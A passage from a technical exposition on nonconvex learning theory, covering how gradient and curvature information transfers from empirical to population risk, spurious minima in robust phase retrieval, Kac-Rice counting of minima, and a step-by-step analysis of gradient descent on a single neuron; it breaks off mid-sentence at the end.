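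The advantage depends on small input norms. A standard Gaussian input in 1,000 dimensions has norm of about 32. The gradient bound grows as $B_X^2/\sqrt n$, which is 1 at a million examples, while $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ is 0.12. The lowest slope of the logistic function on $[-32,32]$ is also about $10^{-14}$, which makes $\mu$ useless. Mei and colleagues avoid this because they need the slope only at typical values of $w^\top x$, which stay moderate for sub-Gaussian inputs. GLMtron, a 2011 algorithm that leaves the factor $\sigma'$ out of its updates, also reaches $1/\varepsilon^2$ without a lower bound on the slope, but its guarantee covers only that algorithm.

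Later work refined these bounds near the optimum. When $w$ is close to $v$, the loss gradients at the two points nearly agree on every example, so a single $\Delta$ for the whole ball is loose there. *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (Li and Liu, 2021) studied losses defined on pairs of examples, as in ranking. It bounded the gradient gap at $w$ by a constant times $\|w-v\|\sqrt{d/n}$ plus a term for the gradient noise at $v$, up to logarithms and lower-order terms. In nearly realisable problems that noise is close to zero. Under gradient domination with $\alpha=2$, the paper obtained an excess risk of order $1/n$, which improves to $1/n^2$ when the best achievable risk is small enough.

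### A kink in the loss brings the dimension back

The chain rule needs a finite $A'$, so the loss gradient must change gradually with the weights. A ReLU violates this. Foster and colleagues study the loss $\max(0,-y\,w^\top x)$ with labels $\pm1$ and weights and inputs of norm at most 1. Its gradient on an example is $-yx$ if $w^\top x$ has the wrong sign and zero otherwise, so it jumps where $w^\top x=0$. They prove that, for some datasets, the vector Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $n\ge d$. For $d=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.32, while the dimension-free rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01.

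Their construction uses $d$ distinct inputs, each repeated $n/d$ times, all with label $-1$. Input $i$ has every coordinate equal to $1/\sqrt d$ except the $i$-th, which is zero. The inputs are linearly independent, so for any subset of them, some $w$ makes the gradient nonzero on that subset and zero on the rest. Given the random signs, the worst $w$ makes the gradient nonzero on exactly the groups of copies whose signs have a positive sum. About half of the $d$ groups have a positive sum, and each contributes about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The inputs are almost parallel, so the contributions add up to order $\sqrt{dn}$ instead of cancelling.

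Dimension-free convergence holds again if few examples lie near the boundary $w^\top x=0$. Foster and colleagues consider only weights $w$ for which at most a fraction $\phi(\gamma)$ of the training inputs have a cosine with $w$ between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. For $\phi(\gamma)=\sqrt\gamma$, the gradient gap shrinks as $n^{-1/12}$. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 requires $10^{12}$ examples, so in moderate dimension a bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ would be far more useful.

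## How much data the transfer needs, and when it fails

Mei and colleagues require $d\log d$ examples. Whether the logarithm is necessary or only a by-product of their proof depends on the loss. The question is hard to settle by simulation, because $\log d$ only doubles between $d=100$ and $d=10{,}000$. If the loss has kinks, the transfer of second-order structure can fail no matter how much data there is.

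### One example can bend the risk downwards

In phase retrieval with the squared loss, part of the logarithmic factor in the sample size is necessary. *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (2016) proved that a constant times $d\log^3d$ examples leave the empirical risk with no *spurious* minima, meaning local minima that are not global. Later work showed that $d\log d$ examples are enough to make the risk convex near the solution $v$. Liu, Wang and Wu (2023) proved in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples* that if the number of examples $n$ grows more slowly than $d\log d$, the Hessian at almost any fixed point near $v$ has a negative eigenvalue once $d$ is large, so the risk is not convex there.

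A single example is enough to cause this. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(3(w^\top x_i)^2-(v^\top x_i)^2\big)\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

An input with $w^\top x_i$ near zero and a large $v^\top x_i$ contributes negative curvature. Among $n$ Gaussian inputs, the most extreme such input has $(v^\top x_i)^2$ of order $\log n$ and squared norm about $d$. It therefore contributes roughly $-(d\log n)/n$ in the direction of $x_i$, while the other examples contribute at most a constant. With $n=5d$ the negative term has size $(\log n)/5$, which eventually exceeds that constant but grows slowly with $d$. In simulations at that ratio, Liu and colleagues found negative curvature within 0.1 of $v$ only when $d$ exceeded about 10,000.

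Gradient descent can make progress despite negative curvature. Liu and colleagues also proved that, if $n/d$ tends to infinity at any speed, $\langle\nabla\hat F(w),w-v\rangle$ is at least a constant times $\|w-v\|^2$ throughout a ring around $v$ whose inner radius shrinks to zero. Small gradient steps from inside the ring therefore still approach $v$. So for this loss, the logarithm in the sample requirement is needed for convexity but not for this weaker property, which serves descent nearly as well.

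### Counting minima with the Kac-Rice formula

The squared loss in phase retrieval has an unbounded second derivative, which is what lets one example do so much damage. For losses with bounded second derivatives, Montanari and Saeed removed the logarithm by counting minima directly. Their tool is the Kac-Rice formula, from the 1940s, which gives the expected number of zeros of a random function. For a function $g$ of one variable,

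$$\mathbb E\,\#\{\text{zeros of }g\text{ in }[a,b]\}=\int_a^b\mathbb E\big[|g'(w)|\,\big|\,g(w)=0\big]\;p_w(0)\,dw,$$

where $p_w$ is the probability density of $g(w)$. The reasoning is short. For $g$ to cross zero within a tiny distance $h$ to the right of $w$, the value $g(w)$ must lie in a window of width $|g'(w)|\,h$ next to zero, and the probability of this is about $p_w(0)\,|g'(w)|\,h$.

To check the formula on a toy risk, consider $\hat F(w)=X\sin w-Y\cos w$ on an interval of length $2\pi$, with $X$ and $Y$ independent standard Gaussians. Its derivative is $g(w)=X\cos w+Y\sin w$. At every $w$, $g(w)$ and $g'(w)$ are independent standard Gaussians, so $p_w(0)=1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the mean of $|g'(w)|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Their product is $1/\pi$, and integrating it over the interval gives 2, which matches the curve's one maximum and one minimum. Counting only the zeros where $g'$ is positive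 gives the one minimum.

With $d$ weights, the gradient of the empirical risk replaces $g$, the absolute determinant of the Hessian replaces $|g'|$, and we count only points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The hard step is computing the expected determinant of a large random matrix. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, did this for Gaussian inputs in the proportional regime, where $n$ and $d$ grow together with $n/d$ fixed. They sort the minima by properties such as training loss and distance from $v$. The expected number of minima with given properties is at most about $e^{-n\Phi}$, where the *rate* $\Phi$ depends on the properties. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one such minimum exists is no larger than the expected number, so when $\Phi$ is positive this probability falls exponentially in $n$.

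### Rate trivialisation and a unique minimum

Montanari and Saeed reduced the formula for $\Phi$ to an optimisation over a handful of numbers, which a computer can solve. Under their conditions for a zero growth rate, which typically hold once $n/d$ exceeds a constant, $\Phi$ is zero for a single combination of properties and positive for all others. They call this *rate trivialisation*. All the local minima then have the same training loss and the same distance from $v$ in the limit, and the theory gives both values, whereas uniform convergence of gradients gives only an upper bound on the distance.

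Rate trivialisation is weaker than a unique minimum, because a risk with $e^{\sqrt n}$ minima also has an exponential growth rate of zero. Montanari and Saeed expect the minimum to be unique but have not proved it. Two minima at the same distance $\rho$ from $v$ are $\sqrt2\,\rho$ apart if their errors are perpendicular. For linear regression with standard Gaussian inputs, both minima have the same population risk, because that risk depends on $w$ only through its distance from $v$.

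The method is also one-sided. A negative $\Phi$ means only that the bound allows exponentially many minima on average, and rare samples can dominate that average. If one sample in $e^n$ had $e^{2n}$ minima and every other sample had one, the expected number would be about $e^n$, though a learner would almost never see more than one. For phase retrieval with a normalised smooth loss, *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) reports that gradient descent succeeds at ratios where the bound still allows exponentially many minima.

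### The Tukey regression experiment

Montanari and Saeed tested their theory on robust linear regression. The label is $v^\top x$ plus noise, the model is $w^\top x$, and the loss on a residual $r$ is Tukey's, $\tfrac16\big(1-(1-r^2)^3\big)$ for $|r|\le1$ and $\tfrac16$ beyond. The loss is flat for large residuals, so outliers don't influence the fit, but the risk is nonconvex. The noise was $\pm A$ for 98% of the examples and $\pm10A$ for the rest.

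With $d=200$, they drew 30 samples for each combination of $n/d$ and noise level, and ran gradient descent on each sample from 30 random points of the unit sphere. They recorded the largest distance between the end points and the number of clusters the end points formed. Both changed sharply at the threshold they had conjectured from the theory, where the lower edge of the Hessian's spectrum at the predicted minimum reaches zero. Runs on the same sample ended at the same point above this threshold and far apart below it. When the squared norm of $v$ is 2.73 times the noise variance, the threshold is at $n/d\approx5$.

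This experiment alone cannot rule out a logarithmic factor, because at $d=200$ the product $d\log d$ is 1,060, close to $5d$, which is 1,000. A run on one sample with $d=1000$ gives weak evidence against the factor. The end points of 50 starts came together as $n/d$ rose from 2.5 to 5, whereas a threshold proportional to $d\log d$ that is at $n/d=5$ for $d=200$ would be at $n/d=6.5$ for $d=1000$.

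The proved threshold is much higher than the observed one. Let $L$ be the largest absolute second derivative of the loss, which is 1 for Tukey's, and let $m$ be its average second derivative over the noise, which is 0.33 at this noise level. Montanari and Saeed's explicit sufficient condition requires, among other things, that $\alpha=n/d$ be at least $9(L/m)^2(1+2\ln\alpha)$, or about 1,250. For $d=200$ that is 250,000 examples, whereas the runs began to agree at 1,000. The theorem also covers only a ball around $v$. Far from $v$, nearly all residuals are on the flat part of the loss, and other minima with a much larger training loss may exist there.

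### Kinks that survive any amount of data

The results so far assume that the loss has second derivatives. *Robust phase retrieval* gives this up. It replaces the squared error by the absolute error, so that a few corrupted labels do less harm:

$$\hat F(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|(w^\top x_i)^2-(v^\top x_i)^2\big| .$$

Each term has a kink wherever $|w^\top x_i|=|v^\top x_i|$. Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths the kinks, so for a unit vector $v$ the population risk is twice differentiable except at $\pm v$. These two points are its global minima. Its other stationary points are zero, a local maximum, and the sphere of vectors orthogonal to $v$ with norm about 0.44. On that sphere the curvature in the direction of $v$ is $-1.57$, so every point on it is a strict saddle. If the second-order transfer of the previous section worked, the empirical risk on a large sample would have no spurious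 minima.

In *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) proved that, for any fixed $d\ge4$, the probability that the empirical risk has a spurious minimum stays above 0.136 as $n$ tends to infinity. The expected number of such minima grows at least as fast as $n^{d/2-1}$.

Their one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Take

$$\hat H(t)=-t^2+b\,|t|,$$

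where $b$ is the average of $n$ independent standard Gaussians. The population version is $-t^2$, which has a maximum at zero. But $b$ is positive with probability one half, whatever $n$ is, and then $b|t|$ outweighs $t^2$ whenever $|t|<b$. Zero becomes a local minimum, in a valley whose rims are at $t=\pm b/2$ and have height $b^2/4$. With 10,000 examples $b$ is typically about 0.01, so the rims are 0.005 from the bottom and 0.000025 above it. More data makes the valley smaller but no less likely.

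On the interval from $-1$ to 1, the values of $\hat H$ and $-t^2$ differ by at most $|b|$, and so do their slopes away from zero. The values and these slopes therefore converge uniformly. The curvature does not, because the slope of $\hat H$ jumps by $2b$ at zero, where $\hat H$ has no finite second derivative.

Smoothing the kink restores the transfer. If we replace $|t|$ by $\sqrt{t^2+\delta^2}$, whose curvature at zero is $1/\delta$, the total curvature there is $b/\delta-2$, which is positive only if $b>2\delta$. For $\delta=0.1$, the probability that $b>2\delta$ is 26% with 10 examples, 2.3% with 100, and about one in eight billion with 1,000. For the full problem, *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval* (2024) proved that a smoothed absolute loss has, with high probability, no spurious minima on noiseless data.

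### Why the number of minima grows

In $d$ dimensions, a spurious minimum needs several terms to have a kink at the same point. Choosing $d$ of the $n$ examples and a sign $s_i$ for each gives $d$ equations $w^\top x_i=s_i\,v^\top x_i$, which determine one point $w$ where all $d$ chosen terms have a kink. This point is a local minimum if the kinks are strong enough to offset the combined gradient of the other examples.

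Wang and colleagues count only the candidates within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the saddle sphere, where the population gradient is no larger than the sampling noise. The estimate has three factors:

- There are about $n^d$ ways to choose the examples, up to a constant that depends on $d$.
- A candidate falls in this thin tube with probability of order $1/n$. The tube restricts two coordinates, the component along $v$ and the distance from the line through $v$, to a width of order $1/\sqrt n$ each.
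- The summed gradient of the other examples has a spread of order $\sqrt n$ in each of $d$ directions, and it must land in a region of fixed size. The probability of this is of order $n^{-d/2}$.

The product is $n^{d/2-1}$. For $d=4$ the expected number grows in proportion to $n$, and for $d=10$ it grows as $n^4$.

A large average could again come from a few unusual samples. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues computed the second moment of the number $N$ of minima they count and used the inequality $\Pr(N>0)\ge(\mathbb E N)^2/\mathbb E[N^2]$. The right-hand side tends to a limit above 0.136 for every $d\ge4$. The true value of $\Pr(N>0)$ is likely higher, since the count leaves out many candidates. For $d=4$, they checked every candidate on 100 random samples at each of six sizes between 12 and 64. At each size, more than half of the samples had a spurious minimum.

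One of the three researchers classified the stationary points in 2021, and the group then suspected that spurious minima existed but could not prove it. The idea of counting minima in the thin tube came from ChatGPT in 2026, and the group then used language models to draft the moment calculations.

### Whether descent methods get stuck

A run that ended at one of these minima would have learned almost nothing, since the population risk on the saddle sphere is 0.94, compared with 1 for the zero vector and 0 for $\pm v$. But the valleys around the minima are tiny, because only $d$ examples have a kink at such a point and each has weight $1/n$ in the average. For fixed $d$, the empirical risk therefore rises from the minimum with a slope of order $1/n$.

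Wang and colleagues tested recovery with $d=100$ and between 200 and 1,200 examples. They started each run at a random point near the saddle sphere, where the minima in their proof lie, and applied a subgradient method, which is gradient descent that uses any valid slope at a kink. They added a little random noise to every step and shrank the steps over time. A run succeeded if it came within 0.001 of $\pm v$ in at most 500,000 steps. The success rate rose sharply near $n/d=4$ and was high for larger ratios. Varying the starting distance from the sphere between 1/128 and 2 made little difference.

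These runs show that a method of this kind usually recovers $v$ given enough data, but not how many spurious minima it avoided. Counting those minima means checking about nine million candidates at $d=4$ and $n=64$, but at $d=100$ and $n=400$ there are about $10^{96}$ choices of examples alone. The theorem fixes $d$ and lets $n$ grow, but gives no bound on how large $n$ must be, so it may not describe samples of this size. It does remove the usual explanation for such success, that the method avoids saddles and there are no bad minima.

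### Convex losses with misleading gradients

One part of the transfer still holds for robust phase retrieval, because the subdifferentials of the empirical risk converge uniformly to those of the population risk. *On the Uniform Convergence of Subdifferentials in Stochastic Optimization and Learning* (2024) proved this at rate $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, for losses that apply a convex function to a smooth one. For general nonsmooth losses, even the subdifferentials can fail to converge uniformly, including when the losses are convex.

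Areces, Duchi and Sommers (2026), in *Finding a Stationary Point of a Stochastic Convex Problem*, give a simple construction, based on one by Tian and Royset (2025), in *Failure of uniform laws of large numbers for subdifferentials and beyond*. In two or more dimensions, take an infinite list of unit vectors $u_1,u_2,\dots$, each separated by some positive angle from all the others. An example $z$ is an infinite sequence of independent coin flips, one per vector, with $z_j=1$ with probability $1-\delta$ and $z_j=0$ otherwise. Its loss is

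$$f_z(w)=\sup_j\;z_j\max(0,\;w^\top u_j-1),$$

which is convex with slope at most 1.

For any one vector, the chance that all $n$ flips come up 0 is $\delta^n$. With $\delta=\tfrac12$ and $n=20$ that is about one in a million, but the list is infinite, so with probability 1 some $u_j$ has all its flips equal to 0. At $w=t\,u_j$ with $t$ slightly above 1, the other vectors contribute nothing because their inner products with $w$ are below 1. Every training loss is therefore zero at and near $w$, so $w$ minimises the empirical risk and the empirical gradient is zero. The population risk near $w$ is $(1-\delta)(w^\top u_j-1)$, whose gradient has length $1-\delta$. This happens at every sample size. For small $\delta$ the gradient's length is close to 1, the maximum for a loss of slope 1.

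The excess risk of this minimiser is only $(1-\delta)(t-1)$. On any bounded set, if the loss has slope at most 1, the empirical risk still converges uniformly to the population risk, so the excess risk of every empirical minimiser in the set tends to zero. The failure therefore doesn't matter to a learner who only wants low risk, but it does matter when the slope is itself of interest. For example, with the loss that sets the width of a prediction interval, the population slope is the error in the interval's coverage.

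One partial remedy is to compare smoothed versions of the empirical and population risks. The *Moreau envelope* of $F$ at $w$ is the minimum over $u$ of $F(u)+\|u-w\|^2/(2\lambda)$, for a fixed $\lambda>0$. *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2018) proves that the gradients of the two risks' envelopes are uniformly close, at a rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, for losses that become convex when a large enough multiple of $\|w\|^2$ is added. A small envelope gradient means that a nearly stationary point lies close to $w$, though $w$ itself may not be nearly stationary. For example, at $t=0.001$ the function $|t|$ has slope 1, but its envelope with $\lambda=1$ has slope 0.001.

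Areces and colleagues proved that, in the convex case, their algorithm finds a point whose population slope tends to zero as the sample grows, but they gave no rate. The algorithm uses one sample to produce about $\sqrt n$ random candidates near a regularised minimiser, then picks the candidate with the smallest slope on a fresh sample. This works because the sample slope at each point chosen in advance converges to the population slope, even though the worst error over all points does not converge to zero.

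Uniform convergence of risk values still holds in all of these examples, and in robust phase retrieval it makes a failed run detectable. The empirical risk near the saddle sphere tends to the population value of 0.94, while at $\pm v$ it is exactly zero on noiseless data. A learner who sees a training loss near 0.94 therefore knows that the run has failed and can start again.

The squared loss of a ReLU neuron also has kinks, where $w^\top x_i=0$. As $w^\top x_i$ increases through zero, the slope of $\tfrac12(\max(0,w^\top x_i)-y_i)^2$ with respect to $w^\top x_i$ jumps from 0 to $-y_i$. If the label is positive, the slope drops and the kink points upwards like a ridge, so no local minimum can lie on it. If the label is negative, the kink points downwards, like the one in $b|t|$. Realisable ReLU data has no negative labels, so it has no downward kinks that could create spurious minima, but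 noisy or agnostic data can have negative labels.

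## Following gradient descent on a single neuron, step by step

The two-example tanh neuron keeps its bad minimum no matter how much data the learner collects, so no theorem about its whole landscape can guarantee a good result. A theorem about one run of gradient descent only has to cover the points that run reaches. Frei and colleagues proved such a theorem for agnostic labels.

Their algorithm starts at $w_0=0$ and uses the whole sample at every step, with a fixed step size $\eta$: $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla\hat F(w_t)$. The inputs have norm at most $B_X$, and the labels lie in a bounded interval. The activation has slope at most $L$ everywhere and at least $\gamma>0$ on the interval $[-2B_X,2B_X]$. The logistic function, tanh and the leaky ReLU (a ReLU with a small positive slope on its flat side) all qualify. The ReLU does not, and the same method gives it a weaker bound. With probability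 at least $1-\delta$, one of the first $T$ iterates satisfies

$$F(w_t)\le C_1\,\mathrm{OPT}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt n},\qquad C_1=12\Big(\frac L\gamma\Big)^3+2 .$$

Here $T$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$, and $C_2$ depends on $L$, $\gamma$, $B_X$, the label range and $\delta$, but not on $d$. The theorem assumes nothing else about the inputs or their relation to the labels.

### Two auxiliary errors

The proof compares the neuron $w$ with the best neuron $v$ through two quantities:

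$$G(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(v^\top x))^2\big],\qquad H(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(v^\top x))^2\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\big].$$

$\hat G$ and $\hat H$ are the same averages over the training sample. $G$ measures how far apart the outputs of the two neurons are. $H$ weights each input by the slope of the activation there, because the gradient of the squared loss contains the same factor. Examples on which the neuron has saturated therefore contribute little to $H$.

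To bound the risk, it is enough to find an iterate with norm at most 2 and a small $H$. If $\|w\|\le2$, then $w^\top x$ lies in $[-2B_X,2B_X]$, where the slope is at least $\gamma$, so $G(w)\le H(w)/\gamma$. The inequality for agnostic labels from the first section then gives $F(w)\le2G(w)+2\,\mathrm{OPT}$.

The running example is a logistic neuron with inputs of norm at most 1 and labels between 0 and 1. The logistic function's largest slope is $L=0.25$ and its smallest slope on $[-2,2]$ is $\gamma=0.105$, so $L/\gamma$ is 2.38.

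### Which way the gradient points

Let $r_i=\sigma(v^\top x_i)-y_i$ be the error of the best neuron on example $i$. The inner product of the gradient with $w-v$ is

$$\langle\nabla\hat F(w),w-v\rangle=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-\sigma(v^\top x_i)+r_i\big)\,\sigma'(w^\top x_i)\,(w-v)^\top x_i .$$

If this number is positive, a small enough gradient step brings the weights closer to $v$.

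Without the $r_i$, every term would be at least $\gamma\,\sigma'(w^\top x_i)\,((w-v)^\top x_i)^2$, because the activation rises with slope at least $\gamma$ between $v^\top x_i$ and $w^\top x_i$. The terms with $r_i$ can have either sign. Young's inequality, $ab\ge-a^2/(2\gamma)-\gamma b^2/2$, with $a=r_i$ and $b=(w-v)^\top x_i$, limits the damage. It uses up half of the positive part and subtracts at most $(L/\gamma)\hat F(v)$. Finally, the slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds $L$, so $((w-v)^\top x_i)^2$ is at least $(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-\sigma(v^\top x_i))^2/L^2$. Together these steps give

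$$\langle\nabla\hat F(w),w-v\rangle\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{L^2}\,\hat H(w)-\frac L\gamma\,\hat F(v).$$

So gradient descent moves the weights towards $v$ as long as the two neurons disagree by more than a constant multiple of the best neuron's training error. Below that level, the labels can move the weights in any direction.

*Proxy Convexity* (Frei and Gu, 2021) turned this inequality into a definition. A function $f$ is $(g,h)$-proxy convex if $\langle\nabla f(w),w-v\rangle\ge g(w)-h(v)$ for all $w$ and $v$. Every convex function satisfies this with $g=h=f$. For other functions, gradient descent reduces the proxy $g$, and a separate argument has to connect $g$ to the loss of interest. Here that argument is the step from $H$ to $G$ to $F$. Frei and Gu also recast several proofs for wide networks in this form.

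### The distance to the best neuron shrinks

One step of gradient descent changes the squared distance to $v$ by

$$\|w_t-v\|^2-\|w_{t+1}-v\|^2=2\eta\,\langle\nabla\hat F(w_t),w_t-v\rangle-\eta^2\|\nabla\hat F(w_t)\|^2 .$$

The squared gradient norm is at most $4LB_X^2\hat H(w_t)+4L^2B_X^2\hat F(v)$. With a step size of at most $\gamma/(8L^3B_X^2)$, its contribution cancels no more than a quarter of the helpful $\hat H$ term, and

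$$\|w_t-v\|^2-\|w_{t+1}-v\|^2\;\ge\;\eta\Big[\frac{3\gamma}{2L^2}\hat H(w_t)-\frac{5L}{2\gamma}\hat F(v)\Big].$$

We call an iterate *good* if $\hat H(w_t)\le6(L^3/\gamma^2)\hat F(v)$. If $w_t$ is not good, the right-hand side is at least $6.5\,\eta(L/\gamma)\hat F(v)$. The printed proof ends with a decrease of only $\eta\gamma L\hat F(v)$, which is about 590 times smaller than this bound for the logistic neuron.

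The squared distance starts at $\|v\|^2\le1$ and cannot fall below zero, so a good iterate must appear within $\gamma/(6.5\,\eta L\hat F(v))$ steps. For the logistic neuron, the largest allowed step size is 0.84, which gives a limit of $0.077/\hat F(v)$ steps. If the best neuron has a training loss of 0.0005, gradient descent finds a good iterate within 154 steps. The argument also works with any larger number in place of $\hat F(v)$. Using OPT plus a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the number of steps at order $\sqrt n$ even if $v$ fits the sample perfectly.

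The decrease relies on the slope bound $\gamma$, which holds only if $\|w_t\|\le2$. The algorithm does not enforce this condition, so we prove it by induction. The starting point lies within distance 1 of $v$. Suppose that $w_t$ does too and that no iterate so far has been good. Then $\|w_t\|\le2$, so the slope bound applies and the distance shrinks again, which keeps $w_{t+1}$ within distance 1 of $v$. Every iterate up to and including the first good one therefore lies within distance 1 of $v$. After that iterate the induction stops, and the distance may grow.

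Starting at zero is convenient, but Frei and colleagues note that any start within a constant distance of $v$ also works. The ball is then larger and $\gamma$ smaller. In high dimension, a random Gaussian start of norm about 1 is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so it lies at most about $\sqrt2$ away. For the logistic neuron, this start lowers $\gamma$ to 0.075 and raises $C_1$ from 164 to about 440.

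In the two-example tanh neuron, a run that starts at zero and never gets further from $v=0.0015$ than its starting point stays between 0 and 0.003. The slope of the tanh on both examples is above 0.999 there, and the run never comes near the bad minimum at $w=5$. The general theorem uses a ball of radius 1, and with inputs of size 10 it has to allow for slopes as low as $10^{-17}$, which makes $C_1$ extremely large. The theorem's ball has to work for every distribution with the same $B_X$, and this distribution needs a much smaller one.

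### From the sample to the population

Everything so far holds for any training sample, because the proof has used only inequalities. It needs probability in two places, both where it relates training quantities to the population.

One is the training loss of the best neuron, $\hat F(v)$, whose gap to OPT Hoeffding's inequality bounds.

The other is the step from $\hat G(w_t)$ to $G(w_t)$ at the good iterate. Because this iterate depends on the sample, the proof uses Rademacher complexity to bound the gap over the whole ball of radius 1 around $v$. The slope of the loss $\tfrac12(\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(v^\top x))^2$ with respect to $w^\top x$ is at most $L^2B_X$ in this ball, so the loss has complexity at most $L^2B_X^2/\sqrt n$. For the logistic neuron, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $G$ exceeds $\hat G$ by at most 0.0021 anywhere in the ball.

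The rest is bookkeeping. At the good iterate,

$$\hat G(w_t)\le\frac{\hat H(w_t)}\gamma\le6\Big(\frac L\gamma\Big)^3\hat F(v),$$

and for the logistic neuron $6(L/\gamma)^3$ is 81. Replacing $\hat G$ by $G$ and $\hat F(v)$ by OPT, at the cost of the two sampling errors, and applying $F\le2G+2\,\mathrm{OPT}$ gives

$$F(w_t)\le164\,\mathrm{OPT}+162\,\big[\hat F(v)-\mathrm{OPT}\big]+2\times0.0021 .$$

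The uniform bound over infinitely many weight vectors adds only 0.004 to the risk bound. The sampling error at the single point $v$ adds far more, because the proof multiplies it by 162. By Hoeffding's inequality, $\hat F(v)$ may exceed OPT by 0.0033 at 95% confidence, which adds 0.53 to the risk bound, more than the largest possible loss of 0.5. Bernstein's inequality is tighter because a loss with a small average also has a small variance. It bounds $\hat F(v)$ by $1.5\,\mathrm{OPT}+1.07/n$, and the risk bound becomes $245\,\mathrm{OPT}+0.022$.

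### Uniform convergence on a smaller set

The trajectory argument still needs uniform convergence, but only over one ball of radius 1 rather than over every weight vector the algorithm might reach. Frei and Gu also use uniform convergence to pass from the sample to the population in their analysis of the single neuron. Proofs for one-pass stochastic gradient descent avoid this step.

Without the induction that keeps the weights in a small ball, we would need a cruder bound on them. With a step size of 0.84, gradient descent on the logistic neuron never raises the training loss, which starts at 1/8 or less. The squared lengths of all the steps therefore add up to at most 0.11, so $T$ steps can move the weights at most $\sqrt{0.11\,T}$ from zero, or about 10 after 1,000 steps. Since $T$ is of order $\sqrt n$, this radius could grow as $n^{1/4}$. The Rademacher bound grows with the radius, so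 the rate would worsen from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/4}$.

The slope bound would worsen much more. The logistic function has slope 0.105 at 2 and 0.000045 at 10, so $(L/\gamma)^3$ would rise from 13.5 to about $10^{11}$. The optimisation and sampling arguments therefore both depend on the iterates staying confined.

A set can play this role only if it does not depend on the sample. A ball around $v$ qualifies because $v$ depends only on the distribution. We could not use a tiny ball around the final iterate, since its centre changes with the sample. The learner cannot locate $v$, but it does not need to, because the algorithm never uses the ball.

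The proof also needs a weaker form of uniform convergence than the landscape theorems do, since it compares only the values of $G$ and $\hat G$, not their gradients. This helps with activations that have a kink, such as the leaky ReLU, because a kink can make the uniform convergence of gradients depend on the dimension but cannot do so for values.

### What a factor of 164 is worth

For agnostic labels, the theorem is useful only when OPT is small. A logistic neuron with zero weights outputs ½ on every input, so its risk is at most 1/8 for any labels between 0 and 1. The bound of $164\,\mathrm{OPT}$ is below 1/8 only if OPT is below 0.00076, which requires the best neuron to predict the labels with a root-mean-square error below 0.039. Above about that level, the starting point is already a good iterate as the proof defines it, so the theorem holds without any training.

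Labels of 0 and 1 never meet this condition. Every neuron in the unit ball has outputs between 0.269 and 0.731, so it differs from each label by at least 0.269, and OPT is at least 0.036. The theorem then bounds the risk by 5.9, which is uninformative because no neuron can have a risk above 0.5.

Part of the factor comes from the accounting and not from gradient descent. One improvement is to replace $F\le2G+2\,\mathrm{OPT}$ by the triangle inequality $\sqrt F\le\sqrt G+\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$, which lowers 164 to 100. A larger one comes from working with $\hat G$ directly. Write $\delta_i=\sigma(w^\top x_i)-\sigma(v^\top x_i)$, and let $s_i$ be the average slope of $\sigma$ between the two inner products, so that $(w-v)^\top x_i=\delta_i/s_i$. Each term of the inner product is then

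$$\frac{\sigma'(w^\top x_i)}{s_i}\,\big(\delta_i^2+r_i\delta_i\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma'(w^\top x_i)}{s_i}\cdot\frac{\delta_i^2-r_i^2}{2}.$$

The ratio of slopes lies between $\gamma/L$ and $L/\gamma$, so the inner product is at least $(\gamma/L)\hat G(w)-(L/\gamma)\hat F(v)$. With the same step size as before, the distance to $v$ shrinks whenever $\hat G(w_t)>2(L/\gamma)^2\hat F(v)$, where $L/\gamma$ is now squared instead of cubed. As the step size tends to zero, the factor 2 tends to 1, but the number of steps grows.

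The table shows the factor in front of OPT for the logistic neuron with unlimited data. Its last column gives how large the best neuron's root-mean-square error must be for the bound to reach 1/8, the worst risk that zero weights can have.

| Accounting | Factor on OPT | Error at which the bound reaches 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues' theorem | 164 | 0.039 |
| Triangle inequality at the end | 100 | 0.050 |
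| Direct use of $\hat G$ as well | 19 | 0.11 |
| The same, with step size tending to zero | 11.4 | 0.15 |

Even the last row gives no useful guarantee when the labels are 0 and 1. A reviewer of the paper by Frei and colleagues pointed out that it has no lower bound showing that gradient descent must lose a constant factor.

In this setting $\gamma$ falls roughly as $e^{-2B_X}$ for the logistic function, so $C_1$ grows exponentially with $B_X$. Some growth with the size of the inputs seems unavoidable without further assumptions. Learning with long inputs and weights of norm 1 is the same problem as learning with short inputs and long weights. *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm achieves any constant factor when the norm of the weights may grow polynomially with the dimension.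 *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) obtains a universal constant factor under assumptions on the input distribution.

The theorem establishes that the risk of gradient descent goes to zero in proportion to OPT as the labels approach those of a neuron and the sample grows. Even if an adversary who knows all the inputs makes a few labels badly wrong, gradient descent cannot end up in a distant bad minimum as long as those labels contribute little to OPT. This holds for every distribution of inputs within the norm bound, including those concentrated in a few directions, whereas Mei and colleagues needed the inputs to vary in every direction.

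### Zero-mean noise

For a noisy teacher, Frei and colleagues remove the constant in front of OPT. If the noise $\xi$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $s$, gradient descent from zero finds an iterate with

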